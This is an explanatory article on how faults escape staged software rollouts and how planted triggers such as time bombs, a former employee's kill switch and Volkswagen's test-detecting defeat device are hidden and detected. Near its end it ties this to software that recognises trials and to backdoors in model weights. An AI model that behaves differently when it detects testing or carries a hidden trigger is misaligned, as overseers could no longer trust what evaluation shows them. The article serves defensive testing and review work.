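Adding one to the year gives a valid date on 1,460 days out of 1,461. On 29 February 2012 it gave 29 February 2013, which doesn't exist, and the program stopped. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012), the server waited 25 minutes for the new virtual machine to respond, then restarted it. After three failures, the server reported broken hardware. The control software then moved the customers' virtual machines to healthy servers, where the same thing happened.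 The alarm came 75 minutes after midnight UTC, when the number of supposedly broken servers reached a safety limit.

Many groups of servers were in the middle of a staged rollout that night. Both the old and new versions contained the fault, so comparing them would not have revealed it, and rolling back would not have helped. The rollout did set off the alarm earlier, because installing the new version created new virtual machines, and each one triggered the fault immediately.

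The repair went wrong in seven groups of servers. Engineers tried it on one server, where the virtual machines started and appeared healthy, and then installed it on all the others at the same time. Their test had not checked whether the virtual machines could reach the network. The virtual machines could not, and those that had been working lost their connections too.

### What to put on the list

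These cases suggest where to look. For a given change, an engineer can go through everything that affects the program and can vary without a new release:

- the date, and how long each machine has been running
- settings, flags and stored data, including any that don't exist yet
- inputs that only some customers send
- operations that people or machines perform rarely, such as creating a machine, rolling back or using a kill switch
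- the versions of other programs that exchange data with this one

For each kind of condition, the engineer compares what occurred during the trial with what could occur in the next year or two, and lists whatever the trial left out. For the Azure program, the trial would probably have included many new virtual machines but no 29 February. For the Cloudflare proxy, the list would have noted that kill switches had been used on some kinds of rule but never on "execute" rules. The list will be incomplete because it depends on people knowing their own system, but it is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong, and each entry suggests a test.

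### Running a copy with its clock advanced

The obvious way to test how a system will handle a future date is to set a copy of it to that date and use it. Organizations did this on a large scale before the year 2000, because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could not tell 2000 from 1900. US bank regulators called this a future date test. The FDIC's *Guidance Concerning Testing for Year 2000 Readiness* (1998) estimated that all Year 2000 testing would take 50 to 60 percent of the time, money and staff that banks needed to get ready.

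The regulators listed more than a dozen dates and told banks to run their systems through the change from one day to the next. Some came from the calendar, such as 29 February 2000 and the end of the first quarter. Others came from programmers' habits, such as 9 September 1999, which was suspicious because many programs used 9999 to mark the end of their input. The list also included 10 January 2000, the first date of the new year to need seven digits when written as 1/10/2000.

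Digital, a computer manufacturer, published a procedure for its OpenVMS operating system that is still sensible:

1. Never do this on a machine in live use. Take the test machine off the network and stop any service that synchronizes clocks. Otherwise the network may reset the test clock, or the test machine may pass its future date on to other machines.
2. Check that no software license will expire during the test.
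3. Back up all the disks and work on the copy.
4. Start the machine with its new date before any application runs, and let it pass through the dates of interest.
5. Restore the original disks and the correct time.

*Don't Touch That System Date!*, an MC Press Online article, gives further reasons for using a separate machine. Passwords may expire when the date jumps forward, and after the clock goes back, nobody can predict how the machine will treat files dated in the future. An engineer can avoid some of these problems by giving one program a false date and leaving the machine's clock alone. ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) recommended date-simulation tools, which do this, as much simpler. But these tools can miss anything that gets its date elsewhere. On the IBM machines that MC Press Online discussed, a background job normally took its date from the system clock, even if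 the program that started it had a false one.

When a test moves the clock forward, the dates in the data have to move too. *Y2K testing* (1998), a post to a mailing list for users of business software, points out that if only the clock advances, almost every customer's bill will look more than 120 days overdue. The test then runs the program on data that no real day would produce. The post recommends shifting the dates in the data as well, and repeating the test for several different dates.

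A future-date test finds only faults in operations that somebody performs while the clock is set ahead. If an Azure engineer had started a virtual machine on 28 February and watched it run past midnight, the test would have passed, because the program created certificates only for new machines. Changing the date also doesn't affect a counter that starts when the power comes on. To test such a counter, an engineer has to start it just below its limit, which requires access to the program's internals. A passed test may also no longer hold once the software changes. Route Fifty's *Test of year 2000 puts administrators on the line* (1998) described government agencies that had to recertify systems after changing the software. Digital itself warned that testing is no substitute for examining the code.

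Computing is now cheap enough that engineers often don't need to guess which dates matter. If a program's tests take ten minutes, running them once for each of the next 730 days takes about 122 hours of machine time, or a little over an hour on 100 machines. This would have caught the Azure fault if the tests included creating a certificate. Programs that calculate dates far in the future need to be tested over a longer range of days. A bank that calculates the last payment on a 20-year loan today is working with dates after January 2038.

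### Switching a path on in stages

A feature flag is a setting that lets engineers turn a piece of code on or off without installing a new version. They can install new code everywhere with the flag off, then turn the flag on for the company's own projects, then for one region, and so on. This stages the use of the code as well as its installation. Google wrote that if the new quota checks had been behind a flag, it would have caught the fault in staging, before customers were affected.

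Whether turning the flag on in stages would have prevented the outage depends on when the policy arrived. If engineers had turned the flag on everywhere by 5 June, before any policy made the new code run, every stage would have passed, and the blank fields would still have crashed every region on 12 June. If the policy had arrived while the flag was off, Service Control would have ignored the blank fields. Turning the flag on for an internal project would then have caused a crash that customers never noticed. Engineers therefore have to turn the flag on after the data that the code needs has arrived, or supply suitable test data at each stage.

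Turning something off is also a change, as Cloudflare found, so a team that plans to rely on a kill switch should use it during the trial on each kind of thing it may have to disable. Even a switch that works takes time. Google's kill switch was ready about 25 minutes into the outage and took another 15 minutes to reach every region. Congdon concluded that kill switches are necessary but no substitute for gradually enabling new code. Flags also add configurations to test. Twenty on/off flags allow about a million combinations, and a trial includes only a few of them. Deleting unneeded flags reduces the number.

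### Releasing configuration and data in stages

The other remedy is to treat a change in settings or data like a change in code. In 2026 Cloudflare described a system called Snapstone that does this. It packages a configuration change, releases it to a growing part of the network, monitors the results and rolls back automatically if they get worse. Teams can use it for any kind of configuration, including a single flag like the one behind the December outage.

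Cloudflare also divided the service that runs customers' own programs into separate copies for different groups of customers. New versions go to free customers first and reach the most critical groups last and more slowly. This limits the damage well but is weaker as a test, because free customers don't use features that only large companies buy, so the early stages will miss faults in those features.

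Releasing configuration in stages can fail too. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft network similar to Cloudflare's, already released customers' settings in stages, with a health check at each one, when it went down worldwide on 29 October 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that a particular sequence of changes, made across two versions of the control software, produced settings that were incompatible with the servers. The health checks passed because the servers loaded the settings, went on handling traffic and reported success. Later, a fault in a background task that cleared away old settings crashed the servers. By then the bad settings had passed every stage, and the system had saved them as its "last known good" copy, the one it was supposed to fall back on.

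A wait between stages catches a delayed crash only if the wait is longer than the delay. Microsoft added stages and lengthened the waits, so a change took about 45 minutes to spread instead of 5 to 10. It also made servers finish all their processing of new settings before they report success, so a fault of this kind now appears within ten seconds. Each server also has a separate process, called the Food Taster, that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. If it crashes, the rest of the server never receives those settings. Microsoft later reported that all this work was complete.

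People can also bypass the stages. In an earlier Front Door outage, on 9 October, the protection system had blocked some bad settings. Engineers then cleaned them up by hand in a way that bypassed the protection system, and the settings spread.

The main drawback is delay, and some changes are urgent. Cloudflare's engineers were responding to a security hole when they caused the December outage, and Front Door's customers expect a change to take effect within minutes. Microsoft releases different kinds of data at different speeds. Its lists of known attacks, which it updates daily, go through several stages with waits of more than 12 hours, because a mistake in them would affect every customer.

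### Trying malformed input

Blank fields are among the easiest conditions to create. A tester takes a valid record, empties one field at a time and runs the program on each version. For a hypothetical policy with 30 fields, this takes 30 runs. Emptying every pair of fields takes 435 more, which is still easy, but trying every possible set of blanks would take about a billion runs.

Fuzz testing automates the search by generating large numbers of damaged or unusual inputs, running the software on them and recording which ones crash it. After the October outages, Microsoft began to fuzz the settings that Front Door's control software passes to its servers, to reach combinations that ordinary test cases might miss.

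This testing would very probably have found the Google fault, provided that it ran the new quota code. It is much better at finding crashes, which are unmistakable, than wrong answers. If somebody set a quota of 10 when they meant 10,000, the policy would still be well formed, and Service Control would enforce it without an error while customers lost access. Testing one record at a time also misses faults that depend on earlier changes. The Front Door settings came from a sequence of changes across two versions, so Microsoft added tests that combine versions.

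Engineers can also make the program reject bad input. Cloudflare now has a written rule that a service must check that its dependencies are in the expected state before it processes anything, and AI reviewers flag code that may break the rule. If new settings are unreadable, its systems keep using the old ones where possible. The company's newer proxy, written in Rust, did not have the December fault. Rust's compiler rejects many programs that might use a missing value.

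### Measuring which paths the canary ran

All the methods so far require somebody to suspect a condition. Engineers can also find untested changes without suspecting one, by using standard tools to record which lines of a program run. They mostly use these tools in tests before release, but the tools can also run on a few canary machines. At the end of the trial, the engineers compare the record with the lines that the change added or altered. If a changed line never ran, the trial provided no evidence about it.

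For Google's new quota checks, the count would have been zero in every region on both the first day and the fourteenth. Anyone could have seen from this that something was wrong with the trial, even without thinking of blank fields.

A plain count of how often each line ran would not have revealed the Cloudflare fault. The faulty line ran whenever the proxy handled an ordinary "execute" rule, so its count would have been very high. The line in the Azure program ran every time somebody created a virtual machine. A line count shows that a line ran, but not which values it ran with or what the program had done just before.

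Recording whole paths, or sequences of decisions, would distinguish the case where the kill switch had skipped the rule. But a program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 paths, and most will never run in any trial. Recording a few combinations that engineers know to be important is more practical. Cloudflare's account lists four common actions that a rule can take: block, log, skip and execute. A table showing which of these the kill switch had ever disabled would have needed only four entries, and the one for "execute" would have been empty.

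### A checklist for the Google case

Suppose an engineer had reviewed the Service Control rollout on 11 June 2025, the day before the outage. The facts below come from Google's incident report, and the tests follow from the methods above.

1. Which of the new code has run? None of the new quota checks, in any region. The 13 days since 29 May count as evidence only for the rest of Service Control.
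2. What would make it run? A certain kind of policy change. Make one in a test region, with correct values, and confirm from the recorded line counts that the new code runs.
3. What else could the policy contain? Blank each field in turn, then try zero, negative numbers and very large ones. One of the blanks crashes Service Control, and the engineer has found the fault.
4. Does the new code depend on the date? The trial included the end of a month but not the end of a quarter. If any of the new quotas reset quarterly, run a copy with its clock set to 30 June and let it pass midnight. If none does, cross this off.
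5. How fast does a policy change spread? To every region within seconds. Copy it to one region first. If quotas really must change everywhere at once, put the new checks behind a flag, let the policy arrive with the flag off, and then turn the flag on region by region, starting with Google's own projects.
6. What happens to customers' requests if a check fails? They fail too. After the outage, Google decided that Service Control should let requests through in that case. For quotas this is reasonable, since the worst result is that some customers use too much for a while. For permissions it could let in people who have no right to the data, so test the two kinds of check separately.
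7. Does the off switch work while Service Control is crashing, and how long does it take? Try it in the test region with the bad policy in place. Then restart every copy of Service Control there at once and watch whether the database can handle the load.
8. What is still untested? Probably the new checks under the full traffic of the largest regions, which no test region can reproduce. Write down when this will first happen and who will be watching, and don't schedule any other policy change for that hour.

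## Triggers planted in code, and how they are looked for

The faults behind the Google and Cloudflare outages were accidental. Someone who plants a trigger can choose a condition that the trial will not include. But the code that checks for that condition usually has to be in the program from the start, so people can look for it before the trigger fires. In the cases below, the conditions were a date years away, the programmer's own removal, and the end of a standard laboratory test.

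### Nine packages set for 2027 and 2028

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish in public registries. NuGet is the registry for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. In November 2025 the security company Socket reported nine NuGet packages that contained destructive code, all published by one account in 2023 and 2024. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, put their total downloads at 9,488. The number of affected companies is probably much smaller, since one company's build machines may download the same package many times.

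The packages did what they advertised. Most of them helped programs read and write databases, and the same account also published three harmless packages, which made it look respectable. The harmful part was about 20 lines of code among thousands. Each time a program sent a query to its database, these lines compared the current date with a stored one. The stored date was 8 August 2027 in one package for Microsoft's SQL Server, and 29 November 2028 in a second SQL Server version and in the packages for the PostgreSQL and SQLite databases. Once the stored date passes, each query has about a one in five chance of shutting down the whole program without an error message.

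A program with this fault has about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of getting through ten queries. Pandya estimates that an online shop sending 100 queries a minute would crash in about three seconds. One minute of testing after the trigger date would therefore expose the fault, but ordinary use before that date would not, however long it went on. The last of the packages came out by the end of 2024, so even the shortest wait between release and trigger was more than two and a half years. That is far longer than any practical release-age delay, a rule that blocks installation of a new package until it has been public for a set time.

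Testing with the clock set to each of the next 730 days would also have stopped too early. For a package published on the last day of 2024, that test ends in December 2026, seven months before the first trigger date. Continuing to the end of 2028 would have revealed both dates, provided the tests sent a few dozen queries on each simulated day.

One of the nine, Sharp7Extend, worked differently. Its name imitates Sharp7, a genuine library for communicating with Siemens industrial controllers, and it included a complete copy of that library. It could shut a program down from the first day, and would stop doing so on 6 June 2028. A test with the clock set to 2029 would have missed this fault, so testing with a future date cannot replace testing with today's date. A second fault began 30 to 90 minutes after the program started, too late for a quick test after installation to catch. From then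 on, about 80 percent of write commands to the controller did nothing, although they appeared to succeed. A one-day canary would trigger both faults, but the engineers might blame the crashes on the network, and they would notice the failed writes only if they read the values back from the controller.

NuGet has since removed the packages, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*. The removal prevents new downloads, but copies already in a company's software stay until somebody deletes them, and both trigger dates are still in the future. Pandya argues that companies would find the crashes nearly impossible to trace, because the developers who installed the packages in 2024 will have moved on and the failures will look random. That seems too pessimistic for a company that keeps a history of its code, which shows who added each package and when, though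 nobody is likely to suspect a package that has worked for four years.

### Code tied to one employee's account

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company headquartered in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. After a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and system access, he began to sabotage the company's systems. According to the US Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025), by August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and prevented people from logging in. He had also written a function that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account.

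On 9 September 2019 the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. The function locked out thousands of users around the world, and the company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and in August a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

Lu didn't need to know when the trigger would occur. His account was active for as long as he had his job, so the condition was false during any trial in that time, however long. The company activated the code by disabling his account, a routine precaution that it could not sensibly have skipped. Many employers do this within minutes of a dismissal because they fear sabotage.

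A trigger that fires when a developer's account is disabled is easy to test for. In a copy of the system, an engineer can disable one developer's account at a time and run the usual tests each time. With 50 developers and tests that take ten minutes, this takes a little over eight hours of machine time. It also finds accidental faults of the same kind, such as a nightly job that a developer set up under his own account and that will stop when he retires.

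Reading the code would have been even quicker. Lu made little effort to hide the function, which he named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" (Microsoft's system for managing accounts). A search for code that checks the status of an individual account would very likely have found it.

### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the US emissions test because their software detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Such software is a defeat device under US law, which forbids it. On 18 September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using one. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015),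 a note for the US Congress, reports that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars. The cars were from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

Volkswagen's software recognized the emissions test by a deployment cue. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice, which lists the software's inputs as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. According to the notice, these inputs "precisely track" the conditions of the federal test. An emissions test has to follow a fixed procedure so that the results for different cars are comparable, but this also lets manufacturers know exactly what the test looks like.

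Changing the conditions of such a test can reveal how a car behaves on the road, which repeating the test cannot. If the car emits far more when a tester turns the steering wheel, at the same speed and engine load, something in the software must be responsible. The tester can see this without access to the code. After accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

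A canary is harder for a program to recognize than a laboratory test because it handles real requests. But the program can often read its machine's name or the rollout percentage, and either may reveal that the trial isn't over. Engineers can therefore run a few copies of the new version with these values set as they will be after full release.

### Exploring both sides of a condition

Changing the test conditions works only if the tester guesses which one matters, and a guess rarely matches a narrow trigger. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a program that starts an attack at 10:06 on 9 November. A test that sets the clock to a random minute of the year has a 1 in 525,600 chance of setting off the attack. Because the minute is written in the program, the paper's tool, MineSweeper, can find it by analysing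 the code.

MineSweeper uses a technique called symbolic execution. The analyst first specifies which inputs to treat as unknown, such as the clock. MineSweeper then runs the program inside a simulated computer, and when the program reads the time, it receives a symbol, t, instead of a number. Instructions that don't involve t run normally. When the program reaches a condition such as "if the month of t is November", the tool examines both branches and records what each one requires of t. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, determines whether each branch is possible and, if so, finds a date that leads there. MineSweeper runs the program again with that date, and the analyst watches what happens. For the attack in November, the solver has to satisfy four simple equations, one each for the month, day, hour and minute.

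Brumley and colleagues tried it on four real programs:

| Program | What activates it | Conditions on the trigger input | Time for the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | dates in February 2004 | 11 | 28 minutes |
| NetSky, an email worm | 26 February 2004, from 6 to 9 a.m. | 6 | 9 minutes |
| TFN, a tool for flooding websites with traffic | commands sent over the network | 14 | 21 minutes |
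| Perfect Keylogger, which records what people type | a word in a window's title | 2 | 2 minutes |

MineSweeper found all the known triggered behavior in these programs without using their source code, even though the makers of the two worms had compressed them in a way that makes them hard to read. At most about 5 in 100,000 instructions involved the unknown input, which kept the formulas small.

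Four programs are too few to show how often the method would miss a trigger, especially as others had already documented what these programs did. On the keylogger, MineSweeper made very slow progress through a standard function that searches text letter by letter for a given string, until the researchers replaced the function with a short description of its effect. A large web service has far more conditions than an email worm, and the number of paths can double with each one. The tool therefore suits a suspicious program, or a small part of a larger one, better than a whole service.

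MineSweeper also requires an analyst to interpret its results. It can show that a program behaves differently on 26 February, but not whether that behaviour is an attack or a harmless feature such as a birthday greeting.

### TriggerScope and its replication

An app store with millions of programs can't have an analyst watch each one. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) tries to automate the detection of logic bombs in Android apps. Tools that search for bad behavior miss many logic bombs because the behavior can be normal for the app. In the paper's example, a navigation app for soldiers requests a route over the network, as it should, but after a certain date it requests a long route instead of the shortest. The unusual part is that the app chooses the route by comparing the date with a fixed value, so TriggerScope's analysis focuses more on the check than on what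 follows it.

The tool reads an app without running it and reconstructs the conditions under which each part of the code would run. It calls a check suspicious if it is narrow, for example if it compares the date, the phone's location or an incoming text message with a value written into the app. It then asks whether the check controls a sensitive operation, such as a connection to the internet. A final filter removes some remaining harmless cases. The researchers ran it on free apps from Google's store that used at least one of these inputs. They assumed that the apps were benign:

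| | Time | Location | Text messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps analyzed | 4,950 | 3,430 | 1,138 |
| Apps with a check on this input | 1,026 | 137 | 223 |
| Apps with a suspicious check | 302 | 71 | 89 |
| Apps where it controls a sensitive operation | 30 | 23 | 64 |
| Apps left after the filter | 10 | 8 | 17 |

Some apps appear in more than one column. Altogether, TriggerScope flagged 35 of 9,313 apps, or 0.38 percent. It found a trigger in all 14 malicious apps in the test. Of three older tools given the same task, two missed more than half of the malicious apps, and the third flagged 69 percent of the benign ones.

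Most of the 35 flagged apps had good reasons for their checks. Some expired on a certain date or counted down to an event, and one displayed a welcome message at a Japanese railway station. But two contained unreported backdoors. One was an app for locking a phone remotely, and the researchers unlocked a locked phone by texting it a string written into the app. The other replied to a certain message with the phone's location. Fratantonio and colleagues conservatively counted both as false alarms.

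Detecting all 14 malicious apps is weaker evidence than it looks. An outside team wrote 11 of them for the experiment, so they may not be typical. Even if they were, the miss rate could be as high as 19 percent by the zero-failure bound.

Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, tried to reproduce TriggerScope's results. TriggerScope isn't public, so they wrote their own version, TSOpen, from the description in the TriggerScope paper. They ran it on 508,122 apps, both benign and malicious. It finished analyzing 405,810 of them and flagged 99,651 of those, almost a quarter. About 98 percent of the triggers it reported involved time.

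To estimate the false alarms, Samhi and Bartel looked up the flagged apps in VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs. They found no antivirus reports for 69,822 of them, or 17 percent of all the apps analyzed. This is their lower estimate, because one antivirus report was enough for an app to count as malicious. Even an app that really is malicious may have been flagged because of a harmless check elsewhere in its code.

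Samhi and Bartel also assembled 11,338 benign apps similar to the original set. TSOpen flagged 3,099 of the apps, and they report a false alarm rate of 27 percent. But TSOpen finished analyzing only 7,297 of them. Fratantonio and colleagues divided by the number of apps that their tool finished. By that method, TSOpen's rate is 42 percent, more than a hundred times the original figure.

It isn't clear why the results differ so much. The list of benign apps in the first study had been lost, and Samhi and Bartel received only 3 of the 14 malicious ones. In those three, TSOpen found the same triggers as TriggerScope. TriggerScope's creators saw no significant problem with the new version. They may have used a filter for common libraries or a shorter list of sensitive operations, but their paper describes neither. The list of operations greatly affects what a tool flags. TSOpen's list had 12,755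 entries, including common operations such as changing the text on the screen. TSOpen flagged a widely used library for scanning credit cards because the library keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit passes.

Samhi and Bartel reduced the false alarms to about 0.3 percent by deleting more than 90 percent of this list, but TSOpen then missed 70 to 95 percent of malicious apps. They counted every unflagged malicious app as a miss, although some may have contained no logic bomb. The share of logic bombs missed could therefore be lower, but probably not by enough to make an automatic verdict reliable.

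A time check alone is not enough to show whether an app is malicious. One app in the study waits for a set period and then sends information about the phone to a stranger's server. Another checks whether the user's 15-day free trial has ended. Both test whether enough time has passed, so to tell them apart, a reviewer has to know what each app is for and whether the code behind the check serves that purpose.

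TSOpen was much more useful as a guide for people. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, starting from the checks it had reported, and took less than two minutes on average to locate the malicious code when there was any. For a company whose software uses 1,000 packages, a false alarm rate of 0.38 percent would mean about 4 packages to examine, and a rate of 17 percent about 170. Examining 170 packages at two minutes each would take less than six hours. The rates for packages may well differ from those for Android apps, and judging an unfamiliar package may take longer than finding the relevant line, but even at ten minutes each, 170 packages would take one person less than a working week.

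### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a package's description as well as its code, so it might be able to judge whether a check serves the package's purpose. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to classify each of 103 files from Python packages as malicious or not, and ten of the files were malicious. They repeated the test with five styles of instruction and up to three settings for the randomness of the answers.

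They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of malicious files a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, and they caught most of the malicious files but often flagged safe ones too. A score of 0.40 could mean that a model catches all ten malicious files and also flags 30 of the 93 safe ones. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI, the main registry for Python, has about 73 safe packages for each malicious one. At the same error rates, this model would raise about 24 false alarms there for every real find, compared with three in the example.

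In a second task, the models had to identify what was wrong with each of 370 malicious packages. The labels came from *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a dataset that marks individual statements as signs of malicious intent and sorts them into 47 types. The models scored 0.69 for the general kind of behavior and 0.48 for the specific signs. They detected familiar patterns, missed signs that depended on the wider context or the author's intent, and reported some that weren't there. A date check is a familiar pattern, but whether it belongs in a particular package depends on the context, so detecting a planted trigger probably depends partly on the kind of judgment the models made badly.

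The samples were also short. Half of the malicious packages had 36 lines or fewer, and none of the safe ones had more than 260, whereas the NuGet packages hid about 20 malicious lines among thousands. Ryan and colleagues found that longer packages were harder for the models. But their only proprietary model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and newer models are much better at working with code, so the score of 0.48 doesn't establish a limit on what current models can do. Socket's AI scanner flagged Sharp7Extend, which is some evidence that such tools can find a planted fault in a large body of working code. However, the packages had been public for at least ten months when Socket reported them.

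Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to choose which packages people should examine, not to explain what a package does. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* proposes fixed rules for typical sequences, such as a program sending a file to an unknown recipient and then deleting it. These rules could block a package before installation. They take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they find only sequences that someone has described.

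### Why no tool can find every trigger

A better tool would miss fewer triggers, but no tool can always be right. Brumley and colleagues point out that the problem includes the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. A procedure that could always tell whether a harmful instruction in a program will ever run would also solve the halting problem. A harmful instruction could be added to any harmless program P so that it runs if, and only if, P finishes. The procedure's answer about that instruction would then show whether P finishes.

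The proof assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have a limited amount, so in principle one could list every state they can be in. But a single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so the proof still holds in practice.

The proof still leaves plenty of room for useful tools. A tool can be right about most programs and answer "don't know" for the rest, as TSOpen effectively did for the fifth of the apps it couldn't finish analyzing. A reviewer can also reject a program because it is too hard to analyze.

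Some conditions are hard to solve because the code doesn't contain the input that satisfies them. A program can check for that input the way a well-designed website checks a password. The website stores only a hash of the password, a number that is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. It can recognize the right password, but someone who steals the hash can't read the password from it. Brumley and colleagues include such a comparison among the cases their solver may be unable to handle. MineSweeper could still go past the condition and examine the code behind it, so the analyst might learn what the program would do without learning when. This doesn't help if the code behind the condition is itself unreadable.

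The fingerprint method does little to hide a date, because there are so few possible dates. Someone who suspects that a fingerprint represents a day in the next 20 years can calculate the fingerprints of all 7,305 days in a fraction of a second. The method works much better for a long random string that only the attacker knows. Hiding a condition also draws attention to it, and Fratantonio and colleagues note that a strict app store could reject an app merely for disguising its checks.

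The trigger can also be outside the program. An app may get its instructions from a server, and whoever controls the server can change them at any time. Reading the app's code then shows only that it follows those instructions. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that TriggerScope would miss such a trigger, although they think it could be extended to check how an app responds to network messages. Anyone who lets a program take outside instructions should treat each new instruction as a new release, much as Cloudflare now treats its settings.

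### What a reviewer can require

Neither people nor tools can prove that a program contains no planted trigger, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. The reviewer can require them to justify every branch that depends on the date, the host (the machine the program runs on) or the identity of a user, and to remove any branch that lacks a good justification.

This is less work than it sounds. In TriggerScope's sample, 1,026 apps contained time checks, which controlled 12,465 blocks of code, about 12 per app. A false alarm here requires only a sentence of explanation, so a false alarm rate of 17 or even 42 percent is acceptable, though it would make a tool useless for rejecting apps automatically. A reviewer also sees only the branches that a change adds or alters, which will usually be fewer than 12.

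A justification should cover these points:

- what the branch is for, with a source that the reviewer can check, such as a contract or a price list
- what the program does on each side of it
- why it needs a fixed date, a particular machine or a particular person, if it uses one
- when somebody can remove it

For example, a shop's program may charge the old price until 1 March because the company has announced an increase for that day. The reviewer can find the announcement and schedule the branch's removal. A database library has no comparable reason to contain the date 8 August 2027. Lu's function would have failed on the third point. A program needs to check whether an account is active only for the user who is logging in, and a person's permissions should depend on his role, not his name.

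A dishonest programmer might disguise a logic bomb as a license check, since many honest programs contain one. Somebody other than the author should therefore run the program with dates before and after the license expires. After expiry, an honest check prompts the customer to renew, while a logic bomb may crash the program, and only on some runs. The tester should therefore repeat the operation. If the chance of harm is 20 percent each time, 14 repetitions are enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

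It also helps to make the branches easy to find. A team can require that all its code get the time from one shared function, and an automatic check can reject any change that reads the clock any other way. The same function lets engineers test future dates without changing the machine's clock. Identity checks can be handled similarly, with one part of the program deciding what each user may do.

Outside packages are harder to review because their authors owe the reviewer no explanation. Pandya advises companies to scan package changes before accepting them and to look for code that depends on the time or on chance. Socket sells a scanner that does this, but the advice is sound with any tool. The reviewer can concentrate on what changed since the last version and on checks in the code that are unrelated to the package's purpose. If a package that formats text starts reading the clock and can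 also shut down the program that uses it, the company can stay on the old version until someone explains why.

The rule covers only branches, so it would not catch the budget program that divides by the number of days until the new year. That program has no branch and needs a test with the clock set forward. A backdoor in a model's weights has no branch to justify either. The rule also doesn't help when the company itself wants the trigger. Volkswagen's software could have passed many reviews by people who knew its purpose, and only someone outside the company had a reason to drive the cars in tests that the software's designers had not anticipated.

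## Choosing how long to wait, and what to do while waiting

A delay gives reviewers time to read a change before it goes live. A release-age delay can also protect a company that doesn't review changes, because other people install the new package first or scan it for malicious code. This works if they notice a problem before the delay ends, as they would have in most of the well-known recent attacks on popular packages.

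### The evidence for release-age delays

Attackers who take over a popular package usually make it act at once, and somebody usually notices within hours. In September 2025, an attacker stole the credentials of one maintainer on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together get more than 2 billion downloads a week. In browser apps, the added code replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the altered versions were public for about two hours.

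In November 2025 William Woodruff, a developer of security tools, examined ten attacks on open-source software and worked out how long each one had to do damage before somebody stopped it. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that eight of the ten had less than a week. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025), a critic of delaying updates, quotes the further result that a 14-day delay would have stopped all but one. The exception was a backdoor in the compression tool xz, which went undetected for five weeks.

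Even if the ten cases were a random sample, the true share of attacks that end within a week could be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. They aren't random, because the list includes only attacks that somebody has discovered and so misses packages that are still dormant. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, an online discussion of his article, Woodruff (writing as yossarian) said that he would have considered even half the measured effect extremely good. GitHub later reviewed 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases, but gave no exact count.

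The attack on axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the internet, followed the same pattern. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) puts axios's downloads at more than 100 million a week. Preparation began about two weeks before the attack, when somebody started deceiving the lead maintainer with a false identity, a fake Slack workspace and an online meeting. They eventually gained control of the maintainer's computer, according to the maintainer's account, which Openwall (2026) excerpts. According to Endor Labs' *npm axios compromise*, the attacker published a helper package at 05:57 UTC on 30 March 2026 and a second version of it at 23:59. The malicious versions of axios followed at 00:21 and 01:00 on 31 March, and npm removed them about three hours later.

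A 12-hour delay would have blocked the attack, though Datadog calls that an aggressive lower bound and notes that the usual advice is a week. The delay would not have blocked the first version of the helper, which was already 18 hours old when the malicious axios appeared. An attacker can publish part of an attack early enough to pass the delay, but the altered axios itself had to be new.

The makers of package managers, the programs that download and install packages, quickly adopted the idea. pnpm and Yarn added a delay setting in September 2025, Bun in October and npm's own program in February 2026. The Python tools uv and pip have one too. In July 2026, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a default three-day delay in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. There is little agreement on the right length. Nesbitt lists delays from two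 hours, for extensions to Microsoft's code editor, to 21 days, for automatic upgrades by the security company Snyk.

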